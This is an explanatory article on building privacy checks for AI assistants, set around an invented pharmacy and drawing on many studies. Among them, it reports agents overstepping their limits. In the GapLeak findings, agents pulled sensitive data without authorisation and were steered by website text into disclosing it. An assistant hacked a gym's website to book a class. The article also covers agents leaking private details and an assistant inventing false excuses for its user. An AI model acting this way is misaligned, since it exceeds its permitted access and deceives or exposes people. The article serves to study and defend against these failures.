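The researchers tested four sets of wishes by putting them in the prompt and giving small models 3,536 requests about 17 invented users. The strictest set allowed only the user's name, while the others allowed contact details, health details or personal tastes.

The models often got this wrong, in different ways. Under the contact-details rule, Qwen2.5-7B refused 76% of the requests it should have answered but shared too much in only 3% of those it should have refused. For Gemma 3 4B, the rates were 38% and 41%.

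The researchers also looked at cases where the user's rule should have turned an answer into a refusal. Gemma behaved as if there were no rule in 74% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B in 51%. These percentages include cases where the model would have refused even without the rule, so they aren't leak rates. They still suggest that the habits a developer trains into a model can outweigh what its user asks for.

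To correct this, Kim and colleagues changed the models' internal activity. They looked for attention heads, the components that carry information between words, whose activity best predicts whether the right response is to share or refuse. For each request, the software tallies these heads' predictions and pushes their activity towards the pattern typical of the winning response. Under the contact-details rule, Qwen's wrongful refusals fell from 76% to 19%, and Gemma made each type of error less than 7% of the time. A company needs access to the model's internals to use this method, and larger models may follow written preferences better without it.

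The formula can only narrow what the assistant shares, so a guest can't choose to tell the hotel more than is necessary under the test. It also treats the data as belonging to the user, but in the case of Mateo Ruiz, the manager's preferences would be the wrong ones to consult.

### When agents copy each other

A check could also learn its norms from behaviour, by treating whatever people or agents usually disclose as acceptable, but it might then learn to accept leaks. In *Got a Secret?*, researchers placed 2,533 AI agents, each with an invented person's private profile, on a simulated forum for 25 simulated days. After a reply that leaked private information, the next reply in the thread also leaked 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a reply that didn't.

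The comparison doesn't show that one leak caused the next, although the researchers call this contagion. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in the introductions community, where neighbouring replies would often both leak even if no agent influenced another. The count is also an upper bound, since the judge saw each post without its thread and could flag a name given in answer to "introduce yourself".

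Even if influence explained the whole difference, leaks would not spread without limit. Each leak would raise the expected number of leaks in the next reply by 0.128 − 0.016, or about 0.11, so most leaks would not cause another.

In a second experiment, the researchers put single agents into frozen copies of the forum and varied how many communities contained planted posts revealing private details, from none to all. Comparing these levels could have given a clearer answer, but the main results don't include that comparison. They show that an instruction not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

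Behaviour is useful evidence of norms that nobody has written down. If pharmacy staff give couriers addresses all day and nobody objects, the practice is probably proper. But frequency alone can't show that a practice is proper, because mistakes can be common too. A check that learned from the forum would become more permissive wherever agents leaked most, and the people whose details they revealed weren't there to object. If other agents then learned from what the check allowed, the mistake would become harder to notice.

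### Four sources of norms

**Majority judgement** is most useful where no rule exists and nobody can ask the person concerned. Even strangers can see, for example, that a logistics officer doesn't need a child's medical notes. The main weakness of this approach is that the majority may not bear the risk. Most customers may be happy for a relative to hear about their order, but that doesn't protect a customer who is hiding medicine from a violent partner.

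Following **individual preference** protects that customer, the only person who knows about the danger. It works badly when a disclosure affects several people, or when others have a legitimate claim to the information, as with diseases that doctors must report.

**Operator policy** benefits from local knowledge. The pharmacy knows which courier has which parcel, and customers can hold it responsible for bad rules. But an operator also has its own interests, and a company that profits from sharing data can write a policy that allows it.

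**The legal minimum** binds the operator too, and it can require a disclosure the operator would rather avoid. But it leaves much undecided. A statute may permit several answers to a question about an absent colleague, including some that would upset everyone in the office.

A reasonable order of priority would start with the law, since an operator can't override legal duties or prohibitions. The operator's policy would settle most of the remaining questions. People could limit what the system shares about them, unless someone else has a right to that information. A user could tell the assistant to share less, but couldn't authorize it to reveal a colleague's secrets. Surveys of other people's judgement would help fill gaps and identify policies that most people would reject.

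In Ruiz's case, this order rules out telling a curious co-worker about the safehouse, but it doesn't settle whether the head of human resources needs to know the reason before she can approve his pay. Someone at the company has to decide that, preferably after asking Ruiz.

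## How can a deployment's norms be written into a check?

After the pharmacy decides who may receive an address, a developer has to put that decision into software. Such decisions are the pharmacy's deployment norms, the rules on who may receive what, and under which conditions, in one use of a system. A filter's settings are the easiest place to start, but they can encode only a small part of these norms.

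### Settings and exceptions

Cloudflare's *PII detection* describes a filter that scans prompts for 13 categories of personal data before they reach a language model. An operator can block every prompt that contains any of them, but Cloudflare warns that this causes many false positives because people mention names, dates and places in ordinary conversation. It recommends starting with the few categories that matter, such as card numbers and social security numbers for a support chatbot. An operator can also log email addresses while blocking card numbers, or apply a rule to a single web address. However, the last example in the guide blocks prompts containing any category, and a developer could easily copy it.

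Amazon's Bedrock filter lets an operator choose different actions for prompts and replies. The pharmacy could mask card numbers that customers type and leave addresses visible in the assistant's answers. But AWS warns that the filter skips tool calls. It could mask an address in a reply to the customer who lives there, yet miss the same address when an email tool sends it to somebody else. If the operator turns on logging, the logs keep the unmasked prompt.

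Some products let an operator set the minimum confidence score for a detection. An example in LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, a guide to software that passes requests to language models, requires a score of 0.8 for card numbers, 0.6 for email addresses and 0.7 for everything else. Thresholds help with recognition errors, but a customer's own address can score as high as a stranger's. LiteLLM can also replace a name such as "Jane Doe" with a placeholder before the model receives the message, then put the name back in the reply. This works well when the person reading the reply supplied the data, but it doesn't help when the assistant takes an address from a database.

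Exceptions are more flexible than categories. Cisco's *Tune PII false positives*, a guide to its DefenseClaw filter, describes how to write them:

1. Run the filter in a mode that only observes, and export two days of findings.
2. Sort the most common findings into real leaks, harmless strings such as test card numbers, and harmless sources such as a template for sales replies.
3. Write a narrow exception for each harmless group and record the reason.
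4. Test the exceptions, load them, and monitor how many findings they suppress.

One of Cisco's examples suppresses address findings only in sessions whose name begins with "sales-replies-", and keeps a record for later audits. Cisco advises against exempting a whole family of personal data or omitting the reason for an exemption, although one of its four examples doesn't include a reason.

Cisco also recommends suppressing no more than 20% of the findings of any one kind. An operator who exceeds that limit has more or less turned the rule off and should rewrite it. In the pharmacy from the first section, 20,000 of the 20,200 addresses that the detector found were proper disclosures. Exceptions would have to suppress 99% of the findings, so by Cisco's standard the pharmacy needs a different rule.

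### Rules that look up the recipient

A better rule is the comparison from the first section, which lets an address through only if it matches the logged-in customer's record. The check has to get the customer's identity from the login software, because if it takes the name from the conversation, a stranger can get the address by typing "I'm Anna Berg". The courier's rule also needs data from the dispatch system.

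The same facts can also control what the assistant retrieves. A proposal in OpenAI's report on a privacy hackathon would use signed tokens to pass the user's permissions along with each request to a tool. If Anna Berg is logged in, the order database returns only her orders, so the assistant can't put another customer's address in its reply. This is an advantage over a filter, which has to recognise an address before it can block it.

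Some rules also need to depend on what has already happened in the session. Databricks, a data company, promotes "contextual policies" in its open-source software Omnigent, which can cap an agent's spending per session or tighten restrictions as risk builds up. A pharmacy could let staff open customer records freely but require a manager's approval after the twentieth in an hour. Using session history would also fix the card-number policy that Sabelfeld and Sands criticised, which revealed four digits per purchase without tracking the total revealed.

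Code can enforce these rules the same way every time, and an auditor can read them. The rules fail when nobody has recorded a necessary fact. If a customer tells the pharmacy by phone that her daughter may ask about deliveries, and the clerk forgets to enter it, the check will block the answer when the daughter asks. The logicians who translated HIPAA into logic had the same trouble with purposes and beliefs.

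Writing the rules by hand is also harder for a general assistant than for a pharmacy. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Tsai and Bagdasarian propose software called Conseca that generates a policy for each task, in a form a person can verify. The abstract on Google Research's profile of Tsai gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on the email's contents, whether the account is for work or personal use, and whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or erase something sensitive. Nobody could list all such combinations in advance. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for company agents now uses the design to check proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language.

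### A written policy that a model applies

Plain-language rules can cover things for which a database has no field, such as "don't hint at the customer's illness". A language model then has to interpret them. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes one such check, PrivacyChecker, which works in a single prompt:

1. The model lists each information flow in the planned message and fills in the five parameters of contextual integrity.
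2. It decides whether to allow or withhold each one, and gives a reason.
3. It applies any extra guidelines from the operator, such as "keep phone numbers private".
4. The agent writes the message without the withheld items.

On PrivacyLens, the benchmark of half-finished office jobs, this reduced leaks from 33.06% to 8.32% for GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also built a live version in which the agent uses real tools such as Gmail and Notion. They compared PrivacyChecker with a general instruction to be discreet, using OpenAI's o3:

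| Test | Leaks with the general instruction | Leaks with PrivacyChecker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tools, static | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, static | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

In all four settings, listing the flows worked better than asking for discretion, but with three tools the agent still leaked in about one case in six. Microsoft reports that agents could still complete their tasks but gives no figure for how often they withheld something the recipient needed.

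Stricter privacy instructions can reduce task completion. In one set of tests with a single agent, *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, measured a violation rate of 10.3% and a task completion rate of 86.1% with no privacy setting. The high setting reduced violations to 2.1%, but completion fell to 74.1%. The low setting reduced completion by five points and violations by only one.

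A model can also apply the same instructions differently between runs. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes results from CIMemories, the benchmark for assistants with memory. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Privacy instructions didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share everything or nothing.

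Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to judge a disclosure. In a talk on *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) gave the example of an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker. The assistant can fill in all five parameters, but the only transmission principle it has is "reply to a Slack direct message". Whether the disclosure is proper depends on facts missing from the request, such as what the coworker has been assigned to do. A lookup in the company's assignment records could supply that information, which a more detailed policy would not contain.

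The pharmacy's developers should therefore put facts from the login and dispatch systems into the classifier's prompt, and ask the classifier only about what code can't decide. Code can compare two addresses more reliably than a model, but a model is more useful for noticing that "remember to bring your glucose meter" reveals a customer's diabetes.

### Keeping data away from the agent

Even a good check can miss something, so another approach is to give the agent less data to reveal. *AirGapAgent* (2024) divides the work between two language models. The first has the task and all the user's data, and selects the data the task requires. The second communicates with the outside party and has access only to this selection, so it can't reveal the rest of the user's data even if somebody tricks it into revealing everything it has.

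In tests with invented users, the design scored about 90% on both usefulness and privacy, even under attack. The same attacks roughly halved an ordinary agent's privacy score. But the model that makes the selection can choose wrongly, and the researchers left open whether the method could offer meaningful guarantees.

Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes two related designs. One derives rules for a task from simulations and enforces them with three firewalls, which cover incoming text, the user's data and the agent's sequence of steps. The other is a form-filling assistant that, before entering anything, prepares a card listing the people involved, the types of data and the purpose, then uses it to decide how to handle each field.

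Developers can also attach labels to data, as TaintDroid did on phones, and let code check them whenever the agent tries to send something. Suppose each label lists the people who may read an item:

```
delivery address    readers: Anna Berg, courier 17, pharmacist
medicine            readers: Anna Berg, pharmacist
both in one text    readers: Anna Berg, pharmacist
```

A text that combines two items may go only to people on both items' lists. The check can therefore stop the agent from sending the combined text to the courier, even if the agent has rephrased it so that no detector recognises the medicine.

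A language model's output can depend on anything it has read, so once the assistant has read the medicine's name, the software has to assume that any later sentence might reveal it. It would then block the message "Deliver before noon" to the courier. The developer can avoid this by using a separate model that never receives the medicine's name, or by allowing a declassification step that releases a few fixed fields, such as the address and the delivery time.

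Labels and restricted access also cover the steps before the final reply. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) traced information through seven models' work and found that the great majority of violations occurred at intermediate steps, where a check on the output can't detect them. For example, an assistant might send a customer's whole medical file to an outside company's scheduling tool and then reply only "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday", which reveals nothing sensitive.

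Telling an agent to use only certain data isn't enough if it can still open the rest. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents lacking information they needed for a task went to more sensitive sources without authorisation. Misleading guidance on a website could then get them to disclose what they had collected. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced this, and made the agents less successful at their tasks. If the delivery assistant never needs medical files, the pharmacy should remove its access to them.

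### Training a model to make the judgement

Another option is to train the model itself to follow the norms. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues first tried a prompt that told models to consider whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make this reasoning more accurate.

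They needed examples with known answers, so they had GPT-4 write them. Each began with a kind of message, an area of life and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 expanded this into a task, listed which types of information were required and which were restricted, and filled in names, values and a conversation. This produced 729 examples, 590 of them for training. The reward was:

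R = required items included / all required items − restricted items included / all restricted items

Suppose a message to the courier requires a name, an address and a delivery time, while the medicine and the customer's date of birth are restricted. A message with only the three required items scores 1. Adding the medicine reduces this to 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. An empty message scores 0, as does one with all five items, so a model can't do well by always withholding or always sharing. A model that ignored the specified answer format got −1.

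After training, 73.4% of Mistral-7B's test answers included everything required and nothing restricted, up from 24.5%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose from 37.5% to 50.0%. The percentages are consistent with 64 test examples for most models but 49 for the untrained Mistral, so the software may have failed to score some of that model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B included all the required items slightly less often after training, so its improvement came only from leaking less.

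The researchers also tested the models on PrivacyLens, which they had not used in training. The table shows Microsoft's figures for the share of actions that leaked something, with a helpfulness score from 0 to 3 in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Reasoning prompt | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
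| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |

The benefit of training is clearest for Mistral. The prompt reduced leaks but made the model much less helpful, while training reduced them almost as much without making it less helpful. Llama's leak rate didn't improve, but it was already low, perhaps because the model did so little that was useful. The other three still leaked in about a third of cases after training.

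The reward finds leaks by searching the output for listed keywords, and Tamber and colleagues criticise it for reducing privacy to that test. A message that called the courier's parcel "her diabetes medicine" would get full marks if the restricted keyword was "insulin". Lan accepts that the reward is coarse but values it for being easy to audit.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, have a way to catch rewording. During training, a second language model reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the private facts, which it hasn't seen. A judge then scores how much it recovered, giving more weight to sensitive facts, and how far the reply advanced the task:

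reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

This was meant for dealings with people whose interests differ from the user's. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget. In two eight-billion-parameter models, training reduced leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised usefulness by up to 11 points.

The choice of 0.5 also sets a norm. A fully useful reply that leaks everything scores 0.5 and a silent one scores 0, so the formula ranks the leak above silence. A pharmacy might prefer silence when the leak would reveal a customer's illness. The researchers wrote their scenarios so that the task never requires the private facts. The results therefore can't show whether a trained agent would reveal such a fact to somebody who needed it.

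Training suits broad habits better than a particular company's rules. If the pharmacy changes its couriers' permissions on Monday, a developer can edit a database rule the same day. Training the change into a model would take new examples and new tests, and it still couldn't supply current data on which parcel is in which van.

### Giving a less exact answer

A check can allow partial disclosure. For example, a pharmacy can tell a courier "keep refrigerated" without naming the medicine, or let a customer confirm a payment card by its last four digits.

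In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on messages that assistants write for their users. Suppose somebody with a second interview for a new job wants an assistant to ask their current manager for time off. The assistant could leave out the reason, give a vaguer one such as "a professional appointment", or invent another, such as a dentist visit. The researchers call these suppression, generalisation and pseudonymisation.

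They ran 792 such scenarios with seven models, once with each strategy and once with no protection. A simulated recipient asked two ordinary follow-up questions. Another model then guessed the private facts from the whole conversation, and a judge rated how well the messages achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient. The overall score was:

(1 − leakage) × usefulness

| Strategy | Average score | Extra exact leaks after follow-up questions |
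| --- | --- | --- |
| Invent another reason | 0.764 | 3.9 points |
| Leave out the reason | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Give a vaguer reason | 0.664 | 11.8 points |

Giving vaguer answers worked worst, even compared with using no protection. Vague answers seemed to lead to follow-up questions, and the models then gave answers closer to the truth. A test that checks only a single reply could miss this.

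However, the scoring counts it as half a leak when the guesser identifies only the general category. A vaguer answer is often meant to reveal that category, so it can lose half its privacy score even when it works as intended. In the pharmacy, "keep refrigerated" would be a success as long as the courier learned nothing more specific.

The winning strategy is also a lie, and it scores well because the recipient believes it and is satisfied. Some people may accept this from an assistant that protects them from a nosy manager, but a pharmacy can't invent a delivery address or a medicine. A company should give less exact answers only if they are true and still let the recipient do the job. It also has to decide in advance what the assistant will say if the recipient asks for more.

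### A policy for the pharmacy

The table below is a policy for the invented pharmacy, which also issues access keys that clinics' software uses to send prescriptions. A different pharmacy could reasonably choose other conditions.

| Sender | Recipient | Data type | Condition | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Customer | Own name, address, phone number and order details, except medicines | Customer has logged in and the item matches their record | Show |
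| Assistant | Customer | Own medicines | Customer has also entered a texted code in the last 15 minutes | Show, or ask for the code |
| Assistant | Courier | Customer's name and delivery address | Parcel assigned to this courier and not yet delivered | Show |
| Assistant | Courier | Medicine in the parcel | Parcel is in the van and needs special handling | Replace with the handling instruction |
| Assistant | Relative | Delivery day and time | Customer has named this relative and not withdrawn permission | Show |
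| Assistant | Pharmacist | Customer's address and medicines | Pharmacist is on duty and preparing this order | Show |
| Key tool | Clinic administrator | New access key | Administrator requested it in this session and hasn't seen it yet | Show once and keep out of logs |
| Anyone | Anyone | Password or access key | Any other case | Block and alert the security team |
| Anyone | Anyone | Other personal data | Any other case | Mask, log and offer help from staff |

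The last two rows make this a policy like HIPAA, which forbids whatever no clause permits. The check applies it as follows:

1. The detector finds each sensitive item in the reply or tool call.
2. The check gets the recipient's identity from the login.
3. It looks up whose data the item is.
4. It finds the matching row and checks the condition against the order, dispatch and permission records.
5. It carries out the action for that item, then moves on to the next one.

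Checking each item separately prevents a permitted address from letting a neighbour's address through in the same message. If the check can't confirm a condition, such as when the dispatch system is down, it treats the condition as false. A courier would then have to phone the pharmacy.

A standard detector isn't enough for step 1. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, has no label for medicines. The pharmacy could search for medicine names from its own catalogue and use a language model to find less direct references to illness.

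### Tests in both directions

Each sentence in the next table appears in two situations. The policy should let it through in one and stop it in the other.

| Sentence | Must pass | Must be stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The delivery address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." | Anna Berg, who lives there, has logged in | A different customer has logged in |
| "The delivery address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." | The courier has Berg's parcel in the van | The courier delivered it last month |
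| "The order contains insulin." | Berg has just entered her code | The recipient is the courier |
| "The parcel will arrive between two and four." | The recipient is the daughter Berg named | Berg withdrew her daughter's permission yesterday |
| "Your new key is …", followed by the key | The administrator has just requested it | The administrator opens the page a second time |

Any check that uses only the text passes exactly five of these ten tests, including one that blocks everything or allows everything. The pharmacy should repeat the tests with the address in a tool call. If a language model makes any of the decisions, each test needs several runs.

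Now consider three replies from the assistant.

Suppose a pharmacy's draft reply to a question about Anna Berg's parcel is "Your parcel is going to 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." If Berg has logged in, the address matches her record and the check allows it. If a stranger has asked without logging in, no rule permits the disclosure and the check masks the address. But "Your parcel is going to [hidden]" still confirms that Berg has ordered from a pharmacy. For visitors who haven't logged in, the check should instead replace the whole reply with a request to log in.

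A pharmacy's message to a courier reads, "Deliver to Anna Berg, 14 Mill Lane, Ashford. The parcel contains insulin." The check keeps the name and address because the courier needs them to deliver the parcel, and it replaces the second sentence with "Keep refrigerated." The courier could still guess that the parcel contains one of a fairly small number of medicines, but the pharmacy accepts this because the insulin would spoil if the courier didn't know to keep it cold.

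**"The courier left your parcel with Tom Reed at number 16, who is at home with flu."** Berg has logged in, but the check masks the neighbour's name, house number and illness because none of them is in her own record, so she can't find her parcel. This over-withholding comes from a gap in the pharmacy's policy, which needs another row that lets a customer see the house number of a neighbour who has accepted their parcel but keeps the neighbour's illness hidden.

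The ten tests would not have found this gap, because the test writer can forget the same cases as the policy writer. The pharmacy could look for such gaps by running the check in Cisco's observation mode and reading what it would have masked.

### What researchers think is missing

Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published on 5 October 2026, introduces a workshop report on how to make agents follow social norms. Nissenbaum is among its authors. Park (2026), who summarises the report in Korean, counts 51 open problems in its 116 pages. The report's central design is a "contextual policy engine", which checks each action before the agent carries it out, and allows it, refuses it or asks the user.

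Asking the user is an imperfect fallback because people who have to confirm too many actions get tired of it, much as developers do with false alarms from secret scanners. The problem grows when an agent gives parts of a job to other agents, because the user can follow less of what they are doing. Testing is difficult too, since an agent plans as it works and may take a different route each time. The pharmacy's ten tests cover a few known situations, but a general assistant could reach the same disclosure in many untested ways.

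The report treats a leak as a privacy failure even when no attacker is involved and the agent has only misunderstood an instruction. It also covers harmful actions that disclose nothing. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website to book its user an exercise class. Park says the agent faithfully followed the request but ignored the norms that should have come first. A table of who may receive which data wouldn't have prevented the hack.

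A policy engine also cannot reject every instruction that comes from outside. In the report's example, an agent ought to respect a comment on a children's website that asks visitors not to swear. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant should follow a customer's note to leave a parcel at number 16, but not one that asks for the next day's delivery list.

Bagdasarian (2025), who helped introduce the report, had named several of the gaps in posts about the field that November, asking how anyone can know what is appropriate, which datasets would speed up research, and who is right when several agents interact. If a clinic's agent asks the pharmacy's assistant for a customer's address, the clinic's policy may permit the request while the pharmacy's policy forbids the answer. The pharmacy's table allows a clinic administrator to receive only a new key, so the assistant refuses, and the clinic's agent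 cannot find out why.

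## When is a fixed rule still the better choice?

The pharmacy's policy is to check the recipient before releasing an address. A stricter pharmacy could ban addresses from its chat, whoever asks. A fixed rule like this depends only on the type of data, so in the first section's example it would stop all 200 leaks but also block 20,000 proper replies. There are still reasonable arguments for fixed rules.

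### When the person asking lies

A contextual check depends on facts about the recipient, and a dishonest recipient can supply false ones. In an emergency, the police can ask a company to hand over customer data immediately, and the company may skip its usual review. According to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), criminals sell stolen government email accounts and teach buyers to send such requests. In *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, Jacobs describes a forged email from a supposed police officer in Florida. Charter Communications replied within minutes with a customer's home address, phone numbers and email address.

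A ban on releasing addresses would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped real police officers from getting them. TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech to get access* points out that the law requires companies to share some data with police. Better verification would often be enough. The digital-rights group EFF describes how Verizon gave a stalker somebody's address and phone logs in response to a fake warrant. Verizon would have exposed the fraud by checking any one of three facts: the warrant lacked a form that the state requires, the named officer didn't exist in that department, and the email came from a service that anyone can use.

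Companies have made similar mistakes with the GDPR's right of access. *GDPR* (2020) tested how organisations handled false requests under that law, and 19 sent out the target's data without further identity checks. At least ten of them had noticed that the sender's email address didn't match the account. One changed the account's login to the impostor's address. Other organisations avoided the mistake by asking the sender to write from the original address or by sending a confirmation there.

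These defences are also fixed rules, but they restrict the procedure instead of the type of data. "Never send records to an address that isn't on the account" stops the impostor and still lets the customer see her own file. However, *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) warns that an organisation that demands extra documents to verify identity collects still more personal data, possibly more than the GDPR allows.

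The danger is greatest when a language model has to work out who the recipient is from the conversation, as simulations by Ebead and colleagues showed. The pharmacy's check avoids this by relying on the login.

### Exceptions that pile up

Suppose a rule shows addresses only to logged-in customers and, if two people share an account, only when both have given permission. Each new yes-or-no condition can double the number of cases, so ten conditions can produce 1,024, more than almost any auditor would check.

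The pharmacy's table is easier to audit because the check blocks anything the table doesn't permit, so an auditor can read the rows one at a time. The auditor still has to look for items that are harmless separately but revealing together. The argument about exceptions is therefore a good reason to avoid exceptions to exceptions, but a weaker reason to avoid using context at all.

Exceptions can also stay in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations about staff who use AI tools without approval. They concluded that small breaches became routine when no visible harm followed, although nobody had formally accepted the risk. A pharmacy could guard against this by giving every exception an owner and an expiry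 date.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A customer can replace a leaked card number within days, but not a diagnosis. In much worse cases, criminals have used data obtained through fake legal requests to harass and sexually extort minors, according to officials and investigators cited in BusinessWorld's *Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data*.

Permanent harm is a strong reason for strictness, but a list of data types doesn't cover all the text that can cause it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web.

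The agent identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 each. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than most. But the direct identifiers were already gone, so a filter for them would have found little to mask.

### Should data types count at all?

If ordinary text can reveal so much, perhaps privacy rules should stop relying on data types. In the law article *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that special legal categories for sensitive data are unworkable because the categories are arbitrary, their boundaries are blurred, and harmless-looking data can stand in for sensitive data. Many laws also protect data that could be used to infer something sensitive, and with machine learning that could mean nearly all personal data. Solove argues that the law should protect data according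 to the harm and risk of using it.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) defend data types in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on data categories in the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". They cite Solove when describing this trend, but "nihilism" is a harsh word for his proposal to replace the categories with another form of protection.

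Engelmann and Nissenbaum mainly argue that many famous AI inferences are weaker than they look. In one study, paid online workers filled in a depression questionnaire, and the researchers used the answers to label each person as depressed or healthy. They then trained a model to predict the label from the colours in that person's social media photos. Doctors diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations, and use questionnaires only as support. The model therefore learned to predict a questionnaire result, not a diagnosis. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting", forcing a complicated idea onto data that happens to be available but has little to do with it.

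This is a good reply for contested ideas such as depression or political orientation. It is less convincing for identity, which has a right answer that Lermen and colleagues' agent often found. A bad inference can also hurt someone if an employer believes it.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum want the law to use all five parameters of contextual integrity, as HIPAA already does. They accept that AI threatens rules based on data type alone more than any others. Their argument supports keeping a "data type" column in the pharmacy's table, but it doesn't justify deleting the other columns.

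Data types also serve Solove's aim, because they give a rough first estimate of harm. According to an abstract reposted on PogoWasRight, the legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed dozens of laws and concluded that the information they treat as sensitive is connected to harm to individuals. A check can recognise a diagnosis in a fraction of a second, but it can't investigate what every recipient might do with it.

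### Rules that anyone can check

A fixed rule is also predictable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, says that clear rules, compared with good judgement, make violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate, and don't depend on anyone's good sense. But it also says that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose.

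Askell and colleagues favour clear rules when mistakes have severe consequences, when judgement may be unreliable, and when flexibility would invite manipulation. Elsewhere they mostly prefer judgement, partly because training a model on a narrow rule may have side effects. They suspect that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't useful to the person, could learn to prioritise protecting itself over the user's needs. They present a company's reasoning about its own models and do not test privacy checks.

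Predictability is a good reason not to let a language model make every decision, but a check can use context and still be predictable. For example, code that looks up the customer's record is just as predictable as a ban.

### The price of a leak

Whether to block a flagged reply depends on how likely it is to be a leak and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that the reply is a leak, L the harm from a leak, and C the harm from wrongly blocking a proper reply. Correct decisions do no harm.

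- Allowing the reply has an expected cost of pL.
- Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C.

Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C. Moving all the terms with p to the left gives p(L + C) > C, so the rule is:

block if p > C / (L + C)

In the pharmacy example, 200 of the 20,200 flagged replies were leaks, so p is about 1%. If a leak is 50 times as bad as a wrongly blocked reply (L = 50, C = 1), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the pharmacy should allow the replies. If a leak is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and the pharmacy should block them all. The break-even ratio is 100, because there are 100 proper replies for each leak.

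This calculation treats all flagged replies alike. Comparing each address with the logged-in customer's record splits them into two groups, even with the sloppy comparison from the first section:

- 398 addresses don't match the record. Of these, 198 are leaks, so p is about 50%.
- 19,802 addresses match. Only two are leaks, so p is about 0.01%.

With either value of L, the pharmacy should now block the first group and allow the second. The table gives the total cost of each policy.

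| Policy | Leaks | Proper replies blocked | Cost if L = 50 | Cost if L = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow every address | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Block every address | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Block only addresses that don't match | 2 | 200 | 300 | 1,200 |

Blocking everything prevents two more leaks than the comparison does, but it also blocks 19,800 more proper replies. Blocking everything is therefore the better choice only if a leak is more than 9,900 times as bad as a blocked proper reply.

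The result depends on a login that impostors can't easily get past. If L is 500, the comparison is better than a total ban only if it misses no more than 39 of the 200 leaks. The number of leaks can also rise, since criminals who discover a weak login will send more requests.

### Costs that don't fit the formula

The formula adds up harms to different people. A wrongly blocked customer loses a few minutes, while a leak may put somebody else in danger. The pharmacy chooses L and C but may not suffer much of either harm. A low total can therefore include a serious injustice to a few people.

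There is also no agreed way to weigh some harms, such as a violent man finding his former partner, against blocked replies. The break-even points make this a little easier, because the pharmacy only has to decide whether a leak is more or less than 9,900 times as bad as a blocked reply. People may still disagree or refuse to make the comparison.

The formula also assumes that a blocked disclosure doesn't happen. In practice, people may find another way to send the information.

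### People who work around a block

*Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations*, a 2020 research review, uses the term "shadow security" for workarounds employees invent when they think they can't comply with an official policy. These employees often care about security, and their workarounds may or may not be as safe as the official solution. The security team usually can't see these workarounds.

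Staff also use software that their employer hasn't approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a review of 107 studies, which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much this happens.

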